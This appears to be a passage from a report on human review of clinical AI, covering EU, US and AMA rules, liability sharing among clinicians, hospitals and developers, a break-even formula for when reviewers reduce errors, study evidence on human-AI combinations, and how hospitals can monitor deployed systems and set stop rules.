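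These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply to AI in these devices from 2 August 2028.

The amendment may also narrow these duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes a new paragraph that allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives at least equivalent protection. The European Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. It could limit a developer's duty to design for oversight (Article 14) while the hospital's duty to provide it (Article 26) stays in force. The amendment also softened the rule on training, so developers and users must now take measures to support their staff's understanding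 of AI rather than to ensure it.

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the thyroid tool would count as a device. The condition concerns time only indirectly, since a nurse with seconds to act cannot review the basis for an alert. It helps determine which software the FDA regulates, but it gives hospitals no guidance on how many alerts one nurse can handle.

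**Arizona's HB 2175** covers health insurers. Since 1 July 2026, it has required a medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity (Arizona Legislature, 2025). The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source" (Arizona Legislature, 2025). An earlier version would have banned the use of AI for such denials, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The enacted wording does not mention AI, so it applies equally to recommendations from AI, a nurse or a simple rule.

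The law adds work to denials, which can deprive a patient of care, but not to approvals. It sets no minimum time for a review. A director with 300 denials a day would need 50 hours to review them at ten minutes each, but only five hours at one minute each. The word "solely" is also weak, because a director who glances at the chart and then follows the software has relied on two sources.

Other state laws that name AI directly may face a federal challenge. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws the White House considers too cumbersome.

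**The American Medical Association's frameworks.** The AMA, which represents US physicians, issued several non-binding documents in 2026. Its June policies describe AI as an assistive tool that should remain under physician oversight. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises an October framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. The framework covers what the AI does, the evidence that it can do it, what it may do and under which conditions, and who is responsible. Both the AI's authority and the level of oversight can increase or decrease with the evidence.

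| Rule | What it asks of human review | Reviewer's time or workload |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people who can override or stop the system | "Necessary support", with no minimum |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Clinicians able to review the basis for a recommendation, if the software is to be exempt | Indirectly, when there is no time to review |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director's own judgement on each denial | Not mentioned |
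| AMA framework for AI agents | Oversight that matches the evidence and the risk | Left to the provider |

None of these would stop a hospital from giving one reviewer 200 outputs an hour. Van de Sande and colleagues list time to examine the output as one of four conditions for meaningful oversight, and a hospital that wants to meet it has to set its own limit on reviewers' workload.

### Sharing responsibility

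Harm can come from a clinician's judgement, a hospital's staffing or a developer's software, so the clinician, the hospital or the developer could be held responsible. The choice among them affects people's reasons to be careful.

| Who bears the cost | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician who signed | Careful checking, but also defensive acceptance | The hospital can raise the workload and the developer can sell a flawed tool at no cost to themselves |
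| The hospital | Enough reviewers and local testing | The hospital pays for defects it could not see |
| The developer | Safe design and honest documentation | The developer may add so many warnings that the blame returns to the clinician |
| Each, for what it controlled | Each party fixes its own part | The patient has to prove which part failed |

Most recent proposals favour the last option. The AMA's October framework assigns accountability by authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The gastroenterology article makes developers responsible for defining the intended use, documenting limitations and validating updates. It makes hospitals responsible for procurement, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response, and clinicians responsible for interpreting the output in light of the patient's condition.

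Three versions of the thyroid case show how this would work. If the nodule was cancer and the endocrinologist ignored clear signs on the image, the endocrinologist is mostly responsible. If the clinic allowed three minutes for each patient, the hospital is responsible for the conditions that made the error likely. If a software update caused the tool to flag ordinary cysts, leading to needless biopsies, the developer should answer for the update. The hospital would share the blame if its records showed a sudden rise in overrides and nobody investigated. An override record can help distinguish these cases if it also stores the software version and the number of cases waiting.

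Workload is the strongest reason to give hospitals a share of the responsibility. A hospital that asks its reviewers to check 40 outputs an hour instead of 20 saves 250 hours on 10,000 outputs. If only the reviewers are liable for the additional errors they miss at the faster pace, the hospital keeps the saving and bears none of the legal cost. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue more broadly that current governance places responsibility on individuals while "obscuring institutional complicity".

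A contract can change how the law divides liability. In an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses, so a hospital may have to pay for its vendor's mistakes. Hospitals should check for these clauses before signing. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's liability framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses.

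The AMA went further in November. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, it will campaign for laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Laws protecting physicians would offset the penalty that mock jurors imposed for overriding an AI, but they could also protect a physician who dismisses good advice without reading it. A narrower law could protect only physicians who had recorded their initial view and their reason for rejecting the AI or its advice.

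Patients would still struggle to prove which party was at fault. The hospital could compensate the patient first and then recover the developer's share. The patient would deal with one organisation, while the hospital and developer, which have the records, would argue over software versions and staffing. This works only if the developer is solvent and the contract allows the claim.

All these arrangements assume that a clinician reviewed the case. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a *JAMA* viewpoint from August 2026 that predicts AI alone will provide better care in cognitive medical tasks than physicians, with or without AI. Its writers include the chief executive of a health AI company and a venture investor, who both have a financial interest in that outcome. Price also expects some systems to work without constant oversight,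 and wants regulators to evaluate them as independent tools. If a hospital lets an AI decide cases that no clinician sees, it should agree with the developer beforehand who will be accountable to the patient, and give the patient the name of a person to contact.

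## Testing whether review makes care safer

The rules on human review require hospitals to provide it, but not to show that it prevents more errors than it causes. Some regulators also rely heavily on review. Great Britain does not treat an AI scribe as a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. According to *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in three AI scribes, that exemption depends on the clinician's review. The paper also notes that the US Government Accountability Office has found few independent studies of how accurate note-taking tools are. A hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers make care safer therefore has to test this itself.

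### Comparing three error rates

A hospital needs error rates for the AI alone, for clinicians alone and for the AI with review, all measured against the same reference standard. It can then compare the AI with review against the AI alone to see whether its reviewers help, and against clinicians alone to see whether the AI helps.

A study that measures only two of the three arrangements (clinicians alone, AI with review and AI alone) can mislead. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, clinicians alone make 120 errors, AI with review makes 105 and AI alone makes 100. A study that left out AI alone would show that the AI cut errors by an eighth, but not that patients would have been slightly safer without the reviewers.

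The AI's error rate without review takes almost no work to collect, because the hospital only has to store each output before the reviewer changes it. The hospital can then compare the same outputs before and after review, and only those that reviewers changed can make the two error rates differ. If reviewers correct 40 wrong outputs and make 18 right ones wrong among 1,000, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* is about 0.005). Clinicians' error rate without the AI is harder to measure, because they have to work through a separate set of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 120 errors per 1,000 to 78, the hospital needs about 800 cases in each group.

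The hospital also has to decide which decisions to score. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 300 past cases one stage at a time and had clinicians rate the potential harm of a sample of the decisions along the way. In the cases from a Chinese cardiology department, the AI often reached an acceptable final diagnosis, but in 55.2% of those successes it had made at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. A hospital that scored only final diagnoses would have counted all of these cases as correct.

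### What override rates leave out

An override rate does not show whether a reviewer is good or bad, although many hospitals already have this figure and it is much easier to collect than a reference standard. In this constructed example, two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 58 | 58 |
| Correct overrides | 40 | 13 |
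| Wrong overrides | 18 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 78 | 132 |

Reviewers A and B both agree with the AI 94.2% of the time, but A prevents 22 errors and B adds 32. They would look the same on a dashboard that showed only agreement or override rates.

Edit logs have the same weakness, as Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out.

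### The break-even error rate

Review can do harm because reviewers sometimes change outputs that were right. Whether it helps overall depends on three numbers: the share of outputs the AI gets wrong (*e*), the share of those errors that reviewers catch (*c*), and the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override (*f*). For *N* outputs:

1. The AI makes *eN* errors.
2. Reviewers remove *ceN* of them.
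3. Reviewers add *f*(1 − *e*)*N* new errors.
4. Review therefore reduces errors only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*).

Rearranging the last line gives the break-even point:

> *e* > *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*)

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, where reviewers catch 40% of the errors.

| | Reviewers wrongly override 2% of correct outputs | Reviewers wrongly override 5% of correct outputs |
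|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 |
| New errors | 18 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 78 | 105 |
| Break-even AI error rate | 4.8% | 11.1% |

At 3 minutes per output, the review takes 50 hours. In the first column, it prevents 22 errors, which works out to about 2.3 hours of clinician time per error. In the second column, the same 50 hours of review results in a net increase of five errors.

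A catch rate of 40% is realistic. Clinicians in the study of 16 Kenyan clinics kept 42% of harmful AI recommendations out of the final notes. The dermatologists who used CORA corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers (34%) but changed 67 of its 644 right answers (10%) to wrong ones. At those rates, review breaks even when the AI is wrong about 24% of the time. CORA was wrong on only 12.5% of these exam-style questions, so the dermatologists' review added more errors than it removed.

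The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the wrong-override rate *f* to the catch rate *c*. Halving *f* from 2% to 1% lowers the break-even point from 4.8% to 2.4%, and so does doubling *c* from 40% to 80%. Doubling reviewers' vigilance is very hard, but asking them to get one new piece of evidence before they override is probably easier.

Reviewers who reduce errors can also start adding them when the AI improves. Suppose an update cuts the AI's error rate from 10% to 3%. At the same catch and override rates, the reviewers in the first column would catch 12 of 30 errors and wrongly override about 19 of 970 correct outputs, so errors would rise from 30 to 37 per 1,000 outputs. As errors became rarer, reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them and make fewer wrong overrides, so the hospital has to measure both rates again after a major update.

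A hospital can test whether review reduces errors by checking its overrides against a reference standard. It does so only when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, so the hospital doesn't need to know how many errors its reviewers missed.

The calculation assumes that overriding a wrong output produces a right decision. That is true for yes-or-no questions, but a clinician choosing among 20 diagnoses may replace one wrong answer with another. If only half of the overrides of wrong outputs end in the right decision, the effective catch rate falls to 20% and the break-even error rate rises from 4.8% to 9.1%.

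### Counting grave errors for more

A simple error count gives a misspelt name in a note the same weight as a missed blood clot. Suppose five of the AI's 100 errors are grave, and the hospital scores each grave error as 50 points and each minor one as 1. The harm before review is 5 × 50 + 95 = 345 points. The reviewers who wrongly override 5% of correct outputs catch two grave errors and 38 minor ones, which removes 138 points. Their own 45 mistakes add some harm back.

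| Grave mistakes among the 45 wrong overrides | Points added | Harm after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 252 |
| One | 94 | 301 |
| Two | 143 | 350 |

The number of errors rises from 100 to 105 in every row, yet total harm falls unless the reviewers make two grave mistakes of their own. The general rule puts an average harm on each side, *h* for a caught error and *k* for a wrong override:

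> *e* > *fk* ÷ (*ch* + *fk*)

In the first row, *h* is 3.45 and *k* is 1, so the break-even error rate falls from 11.1% to 3.5%.

The same weighing applies to real cases. In the London breast screening study, the panels that overruled the AI spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each cancer they missed. Whether that made care safer depends on whether missing one of those cancers is worse than 25 needless recalls. Severity also complicates the g-AMIE result, since the physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved but also removed details the AI had invented.

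Clinicians do not agree well on what counts as serious harm. Ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 AI errors for moderate or severe potential harm in a study by Chen and colleagues, and their agreement was poor (Fleiss' kappa of 0.16). A hospital should therefore fix its weights for harm before seeing any results, and check whether its conclusion still holds if the weights are halved or doubled.

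### What studies of combined performance found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields that compared people, AI and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI. The combination usually did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

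Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their work for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The table gives both results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
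| The better of people alone and AI alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence of a lasting pattern. The second row of the 2026 analysis is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the AI agents' work.

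That row also sets a hard standard. It compares the combination with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher, so a lucky result for either one counts against the combination. A hospital choosing a system also does not know in advance which will do better. Still, the average combination falls well short of that standard, and a hospital should not assume its own will be an exception.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the argument for deferral, but the finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

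*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions on average did not. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also wrongly treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, which makes agreement between the two look like stronger evidence than it is.

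Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design gives most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Their August 2026 revision keeps the main findings. The condition matters because the traffic-light signals in Qazi's second trial improved physicians' scores when some of the advice was wrong. The value of contextual information is also a reason to have a person review cases where the record leaves something out, as it did for Adam Hart's patient.

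Evidence on clinicians who use language models is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies in a search that ended in June 2025. Two of them showed an average gain of 4.9 percentage points on diagnostic and management scores, but Wang and colleagues predict that the effect in a new setting could range from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Three studies found no overall time saving. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always help.

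### What most studies do not measure

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. About 86% reported positive findings, but Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as strong support for review. The findings included faster work and user acceptance as well as accuracy, and about 45 of the 121 positive studies did not compare clinicians with and without AI.

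| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Compared clinicians alone with clinicians using AI | 86 of 140 |
| Also reported the AI alone (diagnostic studies that made this comparison) | 36 of 67 |
| Judged treatment decisions by patients' outcomes | 4 of 26 |
| Measured whether trust matched the AI's accuracy (studies that measured trust) | 6 of 57 |

Nearly half of the comparative diagnostic studies could show that AI helped clinicians, but not that adding clinicians improved on AI alone. Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that it was uncommon for the two together to outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone.

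Most of the studies used short-term measures such as accuracy on a set of images. A more accurate reading helps the patient only if it changes the treatment, and that depends on staffing, referral routes and access to care. It is still rare for trials to follow patients, as MASAI did with interval cancers and the Kenyan trial did with treatment failures. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

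### Rejecting an answer or correcting it

Some AI systems now make a series of decisions about the same patient, so a reviewer's response to one decision affects the next. Chen and colleagues tested how much that response should contain. They took cases in which an AI had made its first clear mistake, froze the record at that point, and let the same AI continue under four conditions:

- It received no feedback.
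- It received a bare rejection, which told it only to reconsider.
- It received a structured correction, with the problem, the right action and the clinical reason.
- It received the same correction as ordinary prose.

Clinicians then rated 150 of these cases without knowing which feedback the AI had received. They judged whether the error was gone by the next decision, and whether a new, unrelated problem that could cause moderate or severe harm appeared within two decisions.

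| Result | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| The error had gone | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The error had gone, and the next decision was defensible and not potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new potentially unsafe problem appeared | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The prose correction fixed 72.6% of errors, so its content mattered rather than its format. When a reviewer can only accept or reject, the AI has to infer what was wrong, and it usually did this badly.

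For every 100 errors, corrections fixed about 49 more than rejections did, but they were also followed by a new unsafe problem in about 10 more cases. Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended with the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new danger. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI kept following corrections after the patient's condition had changed. For example, if a reviewer tells the AI to start a blood thinner and the next morning's results show that the patient is bleeding, it would be dangerous for the AI to keep following that instruction. Claims that the latest evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

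The experiment is a limited guide to human review. The AI systems received feedback without a live clinician first having to notice the error. Nearly all the corrections were sound, whereas a tired reviewer will sometimes send a wrong one. Several of the systems were small models that may follow instructions less well than the best current ones.

The results still affect the break-even error rate. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs, the break-even rate rises to about 17% when they reject outputs without correcting them, because this fixes only a quarter of the errors they catch. With corrections, it is about 6%. Both figures assume that a wrong rejection always spoils a right answer, which overstates the harm. A hospital that buys such a system should let reviewers say what is wrong and have them look again at the next two decisions.

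### Monitoring a live arrangement

A test before launch covers only the AI, reviewers and patients at that time. To keep its figures current, the hospital can combine three checks. Experts can judge every override to find the wrong ones. A second clinician can review a random sample of accepted outputs for missed errors, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. The hospital can also plant known errors among the outputs and count how many of them the reviewers catch.

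With Reviewer A's results, the monthly work would look like this:

1. Experts adjudicate all 58 overrides and find 40 correct and 18 wrong.
2. A second clinician re-reviews 94 of the 942 accepted outputs and finds about six errors.
3. Scaled up, six errors in a tenth of the sample suggest about 60 missed errors in all.
4. The AI therefore made about 100 errors, and the reviewer caught 40% of them and wrongly overrode 2% of its correct outputs.

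At 6 minutes each, these 152 re-reviews take about 15 hours, on top of the 50 hours of ordinary review. One month of sampling is too little to trust the third step, because six errors among 94 outputs are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 13%, or about 28 to 124 missed errors. Six months of the same sampling would narrow the range to about 5% to 9%. Planting 100 errors gives a second estimate of the catch rate, accurate to within about 10 percentage points, although errors that a colleague invents may be easier to spot than those the AI makes.

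Adjudication matters because the human may be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study in which generative AI extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. Human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human staff. An evaluator who treated the staff as the reference standard would have blamed the AI for almost twice as many discrepancies as it caused.

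Hospitals could copy the procedure Chen and colleagues used for their own ratings. Three people scored each decision separately, and the middle score stood unless the scores were far apart, in which case a senior physician decided. The senior physicians also checked a random 10% of the remaining decisions to see whether the referral rule was missing cases that needed their review.

A hospital may want an AI to do some of this scoring, because an AI can score every output. The AI judge that Chen and colleagues used rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, while clinicians rated 23.5% potentially unsafe, so clinicians would have to score a sample and use it to adjust the AI's figures.

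*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations between therapy sessions, recommends more review than occasional checks, which miss important failures, but less than reading every message, which exhausts reviewers. It also lists signs that a provider learns from review, such as changed thresholds, new ways of responding, and closer agreement between automated and human ratings. The last sign is the weakest, because agreement also rises when human raters start to copy the automated score.

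Outcome data can mislead once an alert is in use. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would get worse without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents this in 15 of them. Only 15 flagged patients then get worse, so the alert's positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 30% to 15%, even though the alert is working. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomising who gets the intervention where possible. Otherwise, a hospital can introduce the system ward by ward and compare wards that have it with those still waiting.

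### How rarely anyone reports continuing oversight

Hospitals have few published examples to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on what to measure. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, summarises a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found no validated method for monitoring deployed AI systems, in medicine or elsewhere. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* adds that researchers still have to work out which measures should trigger action, and how to audit a system when the correct answers are known only later.

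*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The article does not name or link to the review, and the original paper remains unidentified, so readers cannot check which deployments it covered or what counted as a formal mechanism. Even if the count is right, some hospitals may have had oversight that the studies did not describe. The finding is a reason to ask vendors and hospitals about their monitoring, but it does not show that clinician oversight ends at deployment.

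One counterexample is *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which describes an AI agent built into a health record system. Its developers evaluated it with controlled experiments, scoring against set criteria, live feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring. They argue that a hospital cannot rely on later audits and complaints to ensure quality.

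### Warning signs and when to stop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several signals for hospitals to watch, including changes in alert rates, clusters of discrepancies, repeated incident reports and unusual behaviour after an update. Most of these signals have more than one explanation, so each needs a follow-up check.

| Warning sign | Possible explanations | First response |
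|---|---|---|
| Alerts rise or fall sharply after an update | The software changed, or the patients did | Return to full checking and repeat the planted errors |
| Overrides fall towards zero | The AI improved, or reviewers stopped looking | Re-review more of the accepted outputs |
| Overrides cluster in one group of patients | The AI does badly there, or reviewers distrust it there | Adjudicate the cluster, and stop using the AI for that group if the overrides were right |
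| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Fatigue, a longer queue or lost skill | Cut the number of outputs per reviewer |
| Wrong overrides outnumber correct ones | The AI improved, or reviewers distrust it too much | Require new evidence before an override |

Small monthly changes are often due to chance. If a reviewer's 58 overrides a month neither helped nor harmed overall, usually between 22 and 36 of them would be correct. A manager should act on a single month's count only when it falls outside that range, and otherwise wait for more data. But a grave error that reaches a patient justifies suspending the system until somebody has found the cause.

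The hospital can use the three error rates from the original test to decide what to stop. If the AI with review does worse than clinicians alone, the hospital should stop using the AI. If it does better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone, review is adding more errors than it removes. The hospital can then review every case only for the kinds of case where the AI's error rate is above the break-even point, and review a sample of the rest. Before making that change, it should check how severe the errors are, because reviewers who add minor mistakes may still be catching serious ones.

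Someone needs the authority to make these changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* would give the staff responsible for oversight the authority to restrict or suspend the AI and to require updates. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* examined two AI deployments in the NHS. It found that monitoring plans and stop rules were among the less complete preparations at launch, and that staff lacked clear routes for escalating a disagreement with the AI. A hospital should write down its stop rules and name the person who can apply them before the system goes live, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it.
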